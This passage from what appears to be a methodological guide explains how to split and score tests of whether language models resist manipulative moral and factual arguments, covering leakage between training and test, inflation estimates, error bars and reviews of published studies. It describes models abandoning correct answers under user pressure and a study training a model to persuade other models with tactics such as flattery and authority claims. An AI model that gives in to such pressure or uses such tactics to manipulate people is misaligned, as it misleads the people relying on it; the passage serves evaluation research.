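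Every argument needs labels for its topic and its moves. If the arguments are newly written, their writers should also record which ones belong together. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, built data for a program that reads a patient's message in Kinyarwanda and judges how urgent the case is. Most complaints came in two versions, one in the patient's voice and one in a carer's, and comparing the text almost never matched the two. Bayizere therefore had the splitting program read the writers' own list of which sentences describe the same complaint. The program stops if the list names a sentence that is missing from the data, since ignoring the error could cause leakage again without anyone noticing.

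Next, the developer links any two families that share a move and finds the connected groups. A connected group contains all the families that can be reached from one another by following links. In the 600-argument example, lying to a patient and cheating for a good cause belong to the same group even though they share no move, because harming one to save many shares the guilt move with the first and the "only outcomes matter" move with the second. Five of the six families form a single group of 500 arguments. The sixth, favouring one's own group, shares no move with the others.

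The last step is to assign whole groups to training or test. With two groups, this allows only one division, 500 arguments against 100. A useful warning sign is the effective number of groups, which Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, calculate from each group's share p of the data:

effective number of groups = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + …).

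Grouping the example by topic alone gives six equal groups, so the effective number of groups is 6. Grouping it by move alone gives seven unequal groups, and the effective number is again about 6. Linking arguments that share either a topic or a move leaves two groups, with 83.3% and 16.7% of the arguments, and reduces the effective number to 1 ÷ (0.833² + 0.167²), or about 1.4.

Real collections can collapse into one large group in the same way. Zheng and Xu linked passages that had nearly identical text or came from the same document. In a collection of government-service documents, the largest group held 1.3% of the passages when they used only the text links, 1.6% when they used only the document links, and 98.8% when they used both. Only two of their six collections collapsed, and they had included one of those because they already knew it would, so the study doesn't show how common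 the problem is.

*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), which evaluates an AI agent that converts database code, reports a typical compromise. Grouping its 1,833 items by both conversion target and documentation family put 96% of them in one group, so the researchers grouped by target alone. This gave 664 groups, and they disclosed that 88 of the 113 documentation families in the test also occurred in training.

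### Dealing with the bridging arguments

The developer could hold out the arguments about favouring one's own group without discarding any data, but this would test the model on only one rhetorical move. To test it on arguments about harming one to save many instead, the developer has to remove arguments until no move appears in both the training and held-out sets.

One way is to remove test arguments that share moves with training arguments. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a data set of fraudulent websites, drops any test site that is too similar to a training site. In the example, this removes the 70 bridging arguments and leaves 500 arguments for training and 30 for testing. The other way is to remove the overlapping arguments from training. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) excluded two items from its training pool because they belonged to the same groups as held-out items. In the example,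 this drops the 190 training arguments that use guilt, emergency or "only outcomes matter", which leaves 310 for training and all 100 for testing.

The developer can also decide separately for each move whether to remove it from training or from the test. Guilt occurs 110 times in training and 30 times in the test, so removing it from the test loses less data. The other two shared moves occur only 40 times each in training, so they are easier to remove there.

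| Arguments removed | Training | Test | New moves in the test | 95% interval if the model resists 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 bridging arguments in the test | 500 | 30 | 1 | 63% to 90% |
| 30 guilt arguments in the test, 80 emergency and "only outcomes matter" arguments in training | 420 | 70 | 3 | 69% to 88% |
| 190 training arguments that share a move with the test | 310 | 100 | 4 | 71% to 87% |

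The intervals use Wilson's method, one of the methods that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends for small tests. The more common formula, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, makes small tests look too precise. In the paper's simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model resisted all 30 arguments, the common formula would give an interval of zero width, while Wilson's would run from 89% to 100%.

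Even Wilson's intervals are too narrow if arguments with the same move tend to succeed or fail together. Bayizere describes an extreme case, a test set of 17,942 rows built from nine sentences, and concludes that it supports no verdict. The 30 triage arguments can show fairly well how the model handles the triage analogy, but they are only a sample of one for new moves in general. Four moves are still few, but they can at least show whether resistance varies from one new move to another.

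Removing 190 arguments from training has a different drawback. It takes away 38% of the training data, including every argument about lying to a patient, and leaves only the loyalty, flattery and expert-agreement arguments. A model trained on so little variety may resist less well than the one the developer intends to release. The developer could train a second model on everything and release that one, but the score would then measure the training method rather than the released model.

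The choice also affects how well the test represents its topic. All 100 arguments reflect the mix of appeals people make for harming one to save many, while the 30 triage arguments reflect one unusual appeal. For this data set, the middle option is probably the best compromise because it loses 16% of the training data and tests three new moves. Under any option, bridging arguments taken out of the test are worth keeping and scoring separately.

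### What splitting algorithms optimise

When thousands of arguments each use several moves, nobody can work out the best removals by hand. Published algorithms find them using a table of similarities between items, and differ mainly in what they are designed to preserve.

Steshin (2023), in *Lo-Hi*, wanted to test whether programs can predict the properties of truly new molecules. The paper's splitting algorithm links every pair of molecules whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which in practice puts 95% of them in one connected group. It then searches for the smallest set of molecules whose removal breaks that group into parts of the required sizes. On one data set it removed 97 molecules (1.5%). A simpler method, which splits first and then deletes every test molecule too similar to a training molecule, removed 1,066 (17.0%).

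*GraphPart* (Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues, 2023) also enforces a threshold while keeping as much data as possible. Its algorithm clusters similar sequences and distributes the clusters evenly across the sides of the split. If a sequence has more close relatives on another side than on its own, the algorithm moves it there. It then deletes the sequences that still have the most close relatives on other sides, and repeats both steps until no close relatives are on different sides. On some data sets, this kept over 50% more sequences than the older practice of thinning the data until no two close relatives remained anywhere.

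Teufel and colleagues also found that assigning whole clusters from standard clustering programs to one side or the other did not separate the sides. Those programs compare each item with one representative of its cluster, so two items in different clusters may still be similar. The same could happen if a developer compared each argument only with one typical guilt appeal.

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, set no threshold. Their program minimises the total similarity between items on different sides. If two arguments count as similar when they share a move, the original split of the example has a total of

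110 × 30 + 40 × 20 + 40 × 20 = 4,900.

A simpler measure is the leakage rate in *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that sort photographs of discarded computer hardware. The rate is the share of test items that have a group mate in training, which is 70 ÷ 100 = 0.70 in the example. If the developer deleted all but one of the 110 guilt arguments in training, the total would fall to 1,630 but the leakage rate would stay at 0.70. The total is a better guide to how much practice the model gets, but the developer should check the rate before claiming that a move was absent from training.

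Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large data sets, so DataSAIL first merges the items into clusters and then assigns each cluster to one side. In one experiment, about 50 clusters were enough for a good split. The program can also keep class proportions the same on both sides. A developer who splits arguments needs this feature, because a split based only on similarity could put nearly all the sound arguments in training and leave almost none to test warranted updating.

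DataSAIL can also split data by two properties at once. Joeres and colleagues use it on pairs of a drug and a protein, and discard any pair whose drug and protein fall on different sides of the split. An argument can be treated as a pair of a topic and a move. All three options in the table above split arguments this way, with different sets of moves in the test set.

Some programs save time by searching for similar items approximately. *Refnd* (2026) splits protein fragments this way and leaves a few test items above its similarity limit. A developer should therefore check the finished split, for example by listing the closest training argument for each test argument. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* includes an automatic test that looks for shared targets, and the paper's original split failed all six of the test's checks.

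### Holding out a move, a phrasing or a writer

The developer can leave out one move at a time instead of starting from a topic. In the example, this takes seven training runs, each on six moves, and gives a separate score for every move. The model may still recognise conclusions it saw in training, so the developer can also remove from the training set the topics in which the held-out move occurs. When the held-out move is guilt, that leaves 300 training arguments about covering up for a colleague, cheating and favouring one's own group, and 140 test arguments on three other topics.

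How much to leave out depends on how closely the moves are related. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, trained the language model BERT on collections of small skills, such as recognising that the negation of a positive statement is negative. They left out one skill at a time, then a whole class of related skills, then one of three types of test. The average score, which combines performance on the left-out material with ordinary accuracy, fell from 86.0 to 78.2 to 69.5 on judging whether a text is positive or negative. From the first step to the last, it fell 3.5 points on recognising paraphrases and 5.8 on reading comprehension.

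The equivalent for arguments would be to hold out only guilt in one test and all the emotional and social appeals in a second. In the example, guilt, flattery, loyalty and emergency account for 410 arguments, so the second test would leave only 190 for training. The developer would need a larger collection, but comparing the results could show whether training on flattery and loyalty had prepared the model for guilt.

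Rewriting arguments avoids having to remove them, but it changes only their wording. The transplant argument includes the sentence "If you refuse, you will be responsible for their deaths." Changing this to "Their blood will be on your hands" removes the stock phrase but keeps the appeal to guilt. Deleting the sentence removes that appeal, but leaves the claim that one person's organs could save five, which is close to "only outcomes matter". Some shared words are also hard to avoid in a moral argument. One model in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* gave high weight to "fair", "wrong" and "infringe" across topics.

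If the developer does rewrite the arguments, sound and bad ones need the same treatment, so that style does not become a cue to which are sound. The developer should also split the arguments before rewriting them. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship identification in Romanian texts, assigns each source text to one side before cutting it into pieces. In the same way, all versions of an argument should stay on the side assigned to the original.

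Using different writers or models for the two sides keeps habits of style from crossing, but it doesn't remove the shared moves. The nearest published example varies the models being persuaded instead of the writers. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a model to persuade Qwen3-14B, then tested it on two models it had not trained against. It persuaded Qwen3-14B in 52% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. Its skill was therefore not limited to the model it had trained against, but a test with only one of the new models would have been misleading. A resistance test likewise needs at least two new writers, each supplying both sound and bad arguments.

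### Test sets from near to far

A graded test changes the topic and the move separately before it changes both, which helps to show where a low score comes from:

| Test set | Topic | Move | Where the arguments come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | Familiar | 50 arguments set aside at random from the training families |
| 2 | New | Familiar | The 70 bridging arguments |
| 3 | Familiar | New | 30 new triage analogies about topics used in training |
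| 4 | New | New | The 30 triage arguments |
| 5 | New | New | Arguments by new writers, written after training |

Setting aside the first 50 leaves 450 arguments for training. A model that does well on sets 1 and 2 but badly on 3 and 4 has trouble with the new move. If it does badly on sets 2 and 4 instead, the new topic is the more likely cause.

Developers without move labels can instead group test items by their similarity to the training data. *Memorization vs. Generalization* (2021) measures each test item's similarity to its nearest training item, then sorts the items into either fixed ranges of similarity or four groups of equal size. Fixed ranges are easier to compare across tests, but some may contain only a few items. Groups of equal size give about equally precise results, but their boundaries depend on the data. For arguments, a similarity score based on words would sort mainly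 by topic, so move labels are preferable.

The fifth set guards against mistakes in the whole design. Its writers start only after the developer has fixed the model, so their arguments can't have entered the resistance training or influenced any decision about it. They should see the list of moves used in training and try to avoid them. Someone still has to label their arguments to check whether they did.

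### How a clean split goes wrong

When arguments are split by labels at only one level, such as family, finer features such as phrases can still appear in both training and test data. Bayizere's first split kept each family of complaints on one side, but every one of its 114,321 test rows was built on a phrase that also occurred in training. The file describing the split had recorded this from the start, but nobody had read that entry. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (2024) found that after proteins were split by sequence, about 30% of the test interactions still had a near-duplicate in training when compared by physical structure. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), keeping identical item descriptions together still left shared brand names on both sides.

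Very broad labels cause the opposite problem. If the developer labels guilt, flattery, loyalty and emergency all as "emotional appeal", more argument families are linked and even fewer splits are possible.

The arguments that a strict split leaves for testing may also be unusual. Oga, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Mass*, applied a standard splitting rule for molecules to a library that had grown from about 29,000 to 227,690. One connected group now held 95.5% of the library, so a test set could contain at most 4.5%. A molecule outside that group was heavier than one inside it 88.1% of the time, so the test measured performance on large molecules as well as on new ones. Arguments that share no move with any others may similarly be longer or more eccentric than most.

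The held-out arguments may also be weak. If the triage analogy rarely sways models, a high score on it is little evidence of resistance. The developer can check this by running the model on the test before resistance training. Suppose it gives in to 40% of the bridging arguments but only 5% of the triage arguments. Then the triage arguments were already easy to resist, and the trained model's score on them should not count as resistance to new moves.

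Choosing a split after seeing the results can produce a good score by luck. If a model's true resistance is 80% on each of six clean test sets of 30 arguments, the best of its six scores will be about 89% on average. Steshin's benchmark reduces this risk by supplying three splits of each data set. Researchers adjust their settings on the first, then use the same settings on the other two and average the results. A developer of a resistance test should also record the grouping rule, similarity threshold and held-out families before training, and use the final test set only once.

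Removing too much can leave no realistic arguments. In the version of the example where arguments combine several framings, only nine triage arguments avoid both guilt and urgency, so each would count for 11 percentage points in a test of those alone. The nine would also be odd, since real pleas to sacrifice one person for many usually mention that time is short or that people will die. *DQI* (2020), a set of measures of data quality, treats very low similarity between training and test data as a fault because it makes a test needlessly hard. Joeres and colleagues likewise warn that their splits give overly pessimistic results if the model is used on cases that resemble its training data.

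How far to go in separating shared moves depends on the written claim. If the claim is about new premises, urgency can appear on both sides of the split, as long as the sound arguments in training are urgent as often as the bad ones.

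## Estimating how far shared moves raise the measured score

If a strict split is impractical, a developer can keep the bridging arguments in the test and estimate how much they raise the score. No one appears to have published this estimate for moral arguments, so the scores in the worked example are invented, and the evidence comes from tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge and from studies of pressure on factual questions.

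### The basic calculation

Let s be the share of held-out arguments whose move also occurs in training. R_shared is the model's resistance to those arguments, and R_new is its resistance to the others. The measured score is their weighted average:

measured resistance = s × R_shared + (1 − s) × R_new.

Inflation is the measured score minus R_new, which simplifies to

inflation = s × (R_shared − R_new).

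In the 600-argument example, s is 0.70. Suppose the trained model resists 90% of the 70 bridging arguments and 50% of the 30 triage arguments. Then

measured resistance = 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 50% = 78%,

inflation = 0.70 × (90 − 50) = 28 points.

Inflation depends on the mix of arguments in the test as well as on the model. With the same gap of 40 points, inflation would be 4 points if a tenth of the arguments were bridging arguments and 36 points if nine-tenths were. A developer should therefore report the gap and the share of bridging arguments separately, so that others can recalculate inflation for a different mix.

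*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) makes the same subtraction for test questions whose text overlaps with a model's pretraining data, the general text it learns from first. The paper calls the result the estimated performance gain. For Llama 1 65B, the largest model studied, the gain was 18 points on HumanEval and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. A large overlap can also have little effect. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on later Llama models, estimates that 52% of the Natural Questions test was contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score.

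For each model and test, Singh and colleagues chose the overlap threshold that gave the most statistically significant gain. This suits their purpose of comparing ways to detect contamination, but it tends to select thresholds at which chance has made the gain look large. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate of inflation should fix the threshold before seeing any scores. Missed overlaps make the gain look smaller, because they raise R_new.

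### Subtracting the score before training

The untrained model also resists some of these arguments. Suppose its scores are 45% and 40%:

| Held-out arguments | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 bridging arguments | 45% | 90% | 45 points |
| 30 triage arguments | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| **All 100** | **43.5%** | **78%** | **34.5 points** |

Training raised the measured score by 34.5 points but raised resistance to the new move by only 10. The table also shows that training added 24.5 of the 28 points of inflation. The other 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 points existed before training, because the untrained model already resisted the bridging arguments slightly better.

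The gain in score measures the effect of resistance training better than the final score does. Although the resistance training did not include the triage analogy, the model has probably met versions of it in pretraining. A final score of 50% therefore reflects both pretraining and resistance training, and subtracting the score from before resistance training removes most of pretraining's contribution. Models can rank differently by gain than by final score. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini finished at 98.6% and Mistral-7B at 79.3%, but GPT-4o-mini had started at 60.1% and Mistral-7B at 35.7%, so Mistral-7B gained more (43.6 points against 38.5).

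Subtraction doesn't remove every effect of pretraining, because later training can bring out knowledge that had not yet affected the score. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compares a model exposed to test questions with an unexposed one, right after pretraining and again after further training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, widened the exposed model's lead on the leaked test but not on another test of the same ability. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, widened its lead on both. Similarly, some of the 10-point gain on triage arguments could come from pretraining material that the resistance training made easier for the model to use.

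An untrained model is also an imperfect baseline because almost any further training can change a score. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a clean model and a contaminated one from the same starting point, so that any earlier exposure affected both. The clean version of Qwen3-8B gained 7.8 points on held-out puzzles without training on any duplicates, and the contaminated version scored 9.9 points higher than the clean one. Comparing the contaminated model only with the untrained one would have attributed nearly 18 points to the duplicates instead of about 10.

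### How precise the estimate is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a proportion p measured on n independent items as

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

For the 30 triage arguments this is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 30), or about 9 points, and Wilson's 95% interval runs from 33% to 67%. The 70 bridging arguments have a standard error of 3.6 points. The standard error of the inflation is therefore

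0.70 × √(3.6² + 9.1²) = 6.9 points,

and its interval runs from roughly 15 to 41 points. The developer can be fairly confident that the score is inflated, but not by how much.

The gain of 10 points is harder to establish. If the scores before and after training came from two separate sets of 30 arguments, the gain would have a standard error of 12.8 points. Both scores come from the same arguments, so Miller recommends averaging the changes on individual arguments. Arguments that are hard before training tend to be hard afterwards, so the subtraction cancels much of the variation in difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results, the standard error falls to 9.0 points.

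The interval still runs from −8 to 28 points, so the training may have done nothing for new moves. Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow in small tests, even when they use the pairing, and recommend a Bayesian method. The developer would need about 190 new-move arguments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. Asking the model to respond to each argument several times helps less than adding arguments. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it.

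These figures are also calculated as if the arguments were independent, but all 30 use the same move. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistics for grouped data, advises against analysing data at a finer level than the level at which researchers assign a treatment. Here the developer assigns whole moves to training or test, so the estimate has to include more than one move.

Suppose the developer collects 120 new arguments, 20 for each of six new moves, and the model resists 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the arguments for the respective moves. The average is 50%. Treating the 120 arguments as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Treating each move's rate as a single observation gives a standard deviation of 32 points and a standard error of 32 ÷ √6, or about 13 points. Miller similarly found that accounting for grouping tripled the standard error on DROP,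 a reading test with several questions about each passage.

A cluster bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. A program draws six times at random from the six moves, allowing repeats, and averages the scores of the arguments that use the drawn moves. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. In this example, the range is about 27% to 73%, compared with 41% to 59% if the arguments were independent.

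Even the wider range is too narrow with only six moves, and a calculation that allows for the small number gives 16% to 84%. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that allowed for the grouping gave accurate intervals at every sample size. The model treats each group's success rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates how widely the rates vary. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates error bars for paired and grouped results.

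The developer should also recalculate the score with each move left out in turn. In the example, the average falls to 42% without the move the model resists best and rises to 58% without the one it resists worst. If the triage analogy is the only move, this check is impossible because leaving it out leaves no data. *Cluster-Robust Inference* says that an estimate with this problem should probably not be believed. A bootstrap on one move would be misleading, since every draw would return 50% and the interval would have no width.

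### Separating shared moves from easier arguments

The gap between 90% and 50% could instead arise because guilt appeals are easier to resist than triage analogies, whether or not they occur in training. Singh and colleagues warn that a poor measure of contamination may just pick out easy questions, and that comparing two groups of questions after training shows only a correlation.

Differences of this kind can be large. Some methods for detecting contamination compare a model's accuracy on original test questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. According to *CleanScore* (2026), models that had never seen HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions, scored about 21 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases. A developer who treated that whole gap as contamination would wrongly conclude that these models had seen the test.

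The score before training is a partial check. In the example, it differs by only 5 points between the two groups, which suggests that they are about equally hard. But the model may still learn to resist one group of arguments more easily than the other.

A stronger check is to change the training data and keep the test arguments the same. Suppose the developer writes new triage analogies on the training topics and trains four models, each on 500 arguments. The analogies replace other arguments, so the total stays constant:

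| Triage analogies in training | Resistance to the same 30 triage arguments |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 80 | 87% |

The difficulty of the test arguments can't explain this rise, because every row uses the same ones. The doses should start low. When Singh and colleagues ignored overlapping text that occurred only a few times in the pretraining data, they missed questions on which the overlap had helped the model. The standard error is up to 9 points in each row, so the developer also needs more test arguments, or several training runs at each dose, before drawing strong conclusions from the shape of the curve.

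The same method works in reverse. Suppose the developer replaces the 190 training arguments that use guilt, emergency or "only outcomes matter" with 190 that use loyalty, flattery or expert agreement. Resistance to the 70 bridging arguments falls from 90% to 65%. The 25 lost points are the effect of sharing the moves, and the remaining gap of 15 points over the triage arguments reflects how easy these arguments are. The inflation of 28 points then has two parts:

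0.70 × 25 = 17.5 points from shared moves,

0.70 × 15 = 10.5 points from easier arguments.

Spiesberger and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on reasoning puzzles, but with only one rate of duplication. They estimated that, for any given test item in a set of Python exercises, about 4 in every 10,000 ordinary training examples were semantic duplicates. To reproduce that rate, they took 10,000 clean examples and replaced 500 with four duplicates of each of 125 puzzles. They then tested the models on 125 other puzzles from the same benchmark.

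After ten passes through the data, the contaminated versions of Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (7 to 9 billion parameters) scored 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points higher than the clean versions on these other puzzles. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. So even a small amount of shared structure can raise the score, but the experiment doesn't show how much a shared appeal to guilt would raise it.

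### When shared moves lower the score

Inflation can be negative. If sound arguments in training often appeal to an emergency, the model may learn to accept such appeals and then give in to bad arguments that use them. If the model resists 40% of the bridging arguments and 50% of the others, inflation would be 0.70 × (40 − 50) = −7 points, and the measured score would understate resistance to new moves.

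Leaked material has also lowered scores in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that all of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was in the model's training data, and that the model did better on GSM8K after its developers removed the leaked material. Marin 32B's developers saw the same effect and attribute it to a mismatch between the format of the leaked questions and that of the test.

In another experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on heavily altered duplicates of logic puzzles lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 8.9 points. They tentatively suggest that the altered puzzles and their worked solutions were too different from the test. The model had already trained on about half of the original puzzles, which makes this result harder to interpret. Similarly, a model trained on moral arguments that use crude guilt appeals might learn a response that fails against subtle ones.

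Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. Suppose the model resists 27 of the 30 guilt arguments in the test, 3 of the 20 emergency arguments and 5 of the 20 that say only outcomes matter. That makes 35 of 70, or 50%, the same as for the triage arguments. Inflation is zero, even though the model resists guilt arguments far more often than the other two familiar moves. The developer should report the gap for each move as well as the average.

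Scores near the top or bottom of the scale can also hide leakage. *Olmo 3* describes a coding test on which the model scored close to zero with or without the leaked data, and a reading test on which it scored almost perfectly either way. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-scan classification tests, subtracts the score without duplicates from the official score. It warns that people routinely misread a difference near zero as evidence that the test was sound.

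### A graded test on factual questions

Shapira and colleagues give a real example of scores at increasing distances from the training material. They wanted to make two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, less likely to give in to a user's unsupported claims about factual questions. They pruned the models instead of training them further, setting to zero 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, the numbers that determine its output.

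To choose the weights, they collected 512 examples for each model in which it had abandoned a correct answer. Half came from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and half from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In half of the examples the user suggested a wrong answer, and in the other half the user only doubted the right one. For each weight w they calculated

predicted effect of removal = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

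where ℓ is the loss, a number that is higher the less likely the model considers a response. The derivative ∂ℓ/∂w shows how quickly the loss changes with the weight. A high positive result means that setting the weight to zero should make the model less likely to give in. Shapira and colleagues averaged this over the 512 examples, excluded weights that mattered most for 512 examples of ordinary behaviour, and removed the 1,000 highest-ranked of the rest.

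They then tested the pruned models on new questions, new wording, a new data set and new forms of influence. The flip rates were:

| What the test changed | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Questions, with close paraphrases of the claim | 57.6% | 40.3% | 50.6% | 27.9% |
| Questions, with more natural wording | 54.2% | 35.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% |
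| Data set (OpenBookQA), with the original wording | 58.9% | 39.0% | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Form of influence: the user wants a certain answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| Form of influence: the user objects after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| Form of influence: the user attaches a reason | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

Pruning reduced the flip rate by at least 17 points in every row. Removing 1,000 randomly chosen weights of similar size changed it by less than one point.

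The table also shows why the score before training matters. After pruning, Llama's flip rate fell from 57.4% to 37.5% on claims with familiar wording, a drop of 19.9 points, and from 89.7% to 55.4% on claims with a reason attached, a drop of 34.3 points. The scores after pruning alone would make the effect seem weaker on the new form, even though the drop there was larger.

Some of the new forms closely resemble the claims used to choose the weights. A typical claim in that set was "I believe the answer is" followed by an option. In a typical objection after the model's answer, the user repeats that they still think the option is more likely, which is much the same move. The reasons users give are also thin, such as a statement that the wording of the question rules out the other choices. The clearest new move is when the user says only that they want a certain answer, which is no evidence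 that the answer is right. In that case, the flip rate fell by 19 points for Llama and 38 for Qwen.

Shapira and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a response gives in to the user. Averaged over the two models, its accuracy was 99.4% on new questions with the original wording and 99.5% on close paraphrases. Accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing when the user objected after the answer (50.8%) or attached a reason (51.8%).

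On the two new forms, the probe still tended to score responses that give in higher than those that don't. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random response of the first kind above a random one of the second, was 0.79 and 0.75. But the threshold it had learned for separating the two kinds no longer worked. A developer could set a new threshold using examples of a new form, but that form would then no longer be held out.

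Suppose 70% of a test uses the original wording and 30% uses objections after the answer. With these figures, the test would overstate how well the probe handles the new form and understate how well pruning does. By the formula, the probe's accuracy would be 0.70 × 99.4% + 0.30 × 50.8% = 84.8%, which is 34 points higher than on the new form alone. Pruning would reduce Llama's flip rate by 0.70 × 19.9 + 0.30 × 36.1 = 24.8 points, which is 11 points less than on the new form alone.

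The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe. Its training data contained only single messages in which the user suggests a wrong answer, while the examples used for pruning included follow-up messages. Both new forms in the probe's test were follow-ups. The probe's score also measures how well it classifies fixed responses, not whether a model changes its answer. Even so, the size of the gap clearly depends on the method, so a developer who changes the training method has to estimate inflation again.

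A gap can also appear without any training examples. Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to consider whether a user's claim is correct before agreeing. This reduced Llama's flip rate from 57.4% to 21.8% on the original wording, but only from 89.7% to 79.2% when the user attached a reason. The instruction had not been fitted to either form, so the difference cannot be leakage from examples and instead arose because reasons were harder to counter with this instruction.

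Pruning may have worked on so many forms partly because it made the models less responsive to claims in general. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that answer. In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a user's false claim by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's correction by 53%. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%. When they selected weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. The overlap was 1% or less when they selected weights for plain factual recall.

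Other methods, including several instructions and direct changes to the models' activity, had the same side effect. Those that reduced agreement with the user more also tended to reduce agreement with reliable sources more, with a correlation of 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for the two open ones. A method that makes a model less responsive to every claim will show little inflation, as would a policy of never changing the answer. The developer therefore also needs the same before-and-after table for sound arguments, measuring acceptance instead of resistance.

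Pruning had little effect on moral judgments. Shapira and colleagues also tested how often the models reversed a verdict on an everyday moral dilemma under pressure from the user. The reversal rate fell from 33% to 28% for Llama and from 54% to 52% for Qwen, so the wide transfer they found on factual questions is weak evidence that resistance to moral arguments would transfer.

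## Judging published tests of persuasion resistance

A reader of a published study usually can't retrain the model or relabel the arguments. But the methods section and appendices often give enough detail to work out what a good score supports. Five questions cover most of it:

1. What was new in the test: the questions, the topics, the persuasion techniques or the writers?
2. Which techniques occurred in both training and test?
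3. Did the training and test messages share a stock sentence or a generating model?
4. Could a model score well without weighing the argument, for example by never changing its answer or by always choosing the safest option?
5. How did the model score before training, and how does it score with an instruction to resist in place of training?

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 show how much the answers matter. They test models on trivia, academic subjects, medicine, hate speech and safety. None holds out a persuasion technique or trains a model on moral arguments, although judging hate speech and choosing a safe answer are close to moral judgment.

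### New questions, familiar techniques

Tan and colleagues built their test, DuET-PD, from 1,300 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and 946 on safety. They used half of the questions for training and half for testing, and balanced the halves by source, subject (19 categories) and whether Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly before training. This makes the halves about equally hard, which helps when comparing training methods. It also puts every subject in both halves, so only the individual questions are new in the test half.

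Training and test also use the same techniques. Besides its six techniques, the test includes plain repetition, in which a message asserts an answer without giving a reason. The sample counts show that training covered all seven approaches. Each question yields six training pairs per approach, so the 24,486 pairs with misleading messages come from 583 questions (583 × 7 × 6), and the 22,722 pairs with corrections come from 541. These add up to the 1,124 questions in the training half.

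Huang and colleagues trained each of their six models on 400 of its own failures and tested it on another 100. The cases mix a baseline with six strategies: claiming authority, claiming to belong to the model's own group, polite wording, statistics, and instructions that give the model low self-esteem or a confirmation bias. They balanced the training and test sets by question source, not by strategy, and held out no strategy for the test.

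A program also compared the text of the training and test questions and found none in common for any model. Huang and colleagues conclude that their results reflect generalisation and not memorised examples. That is fair for the questions, although comparing exact text can't detect rewording. But the program did not compare tactics, so its result doesn't show that the models can resist tactics they weren't trained on.

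The test may also cover fewer tactics than its design lists. In the detailed results for four of the open models, the scores for polite wording and for statistics match the baseline score to one decimal place in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question source. Different messages would rarely produce such exact agreement. The accompanying note mentions baseline-only testing for just one model, Qwen-2.5-72B, which is not among these four.

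The random split in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* also puts the same 11 strategies in both the training and held-out sets. The study trains the persuader, so its scores are not evidence that training can make a model resist persuasion. After training, success rates rose in all 12 conditions (the 11 strategies plus no strategy) for Llama-3.1-8B and in 11 of 12 for Falcon-3-7B, but fell in eight of 12 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper's claim that training improved persuasion under nearly all strategies therefore holds for Llama and Falcon but not for Qwen.

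The study is more useful for deciding which technique to hold out. When GPT-4o tried to persuade itself of false facts, flattery worked in 3% to 8% of cases, depending on the subject. The fluency effect, which relies on easily understood wording, worked in 15% to 35%. At these rates, GPT-4o would resist held-out flattery in over 90% of cases before any training, so a high score afterwards would be weak evidence that the training helped.

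### How closely FARM matches the training appeals

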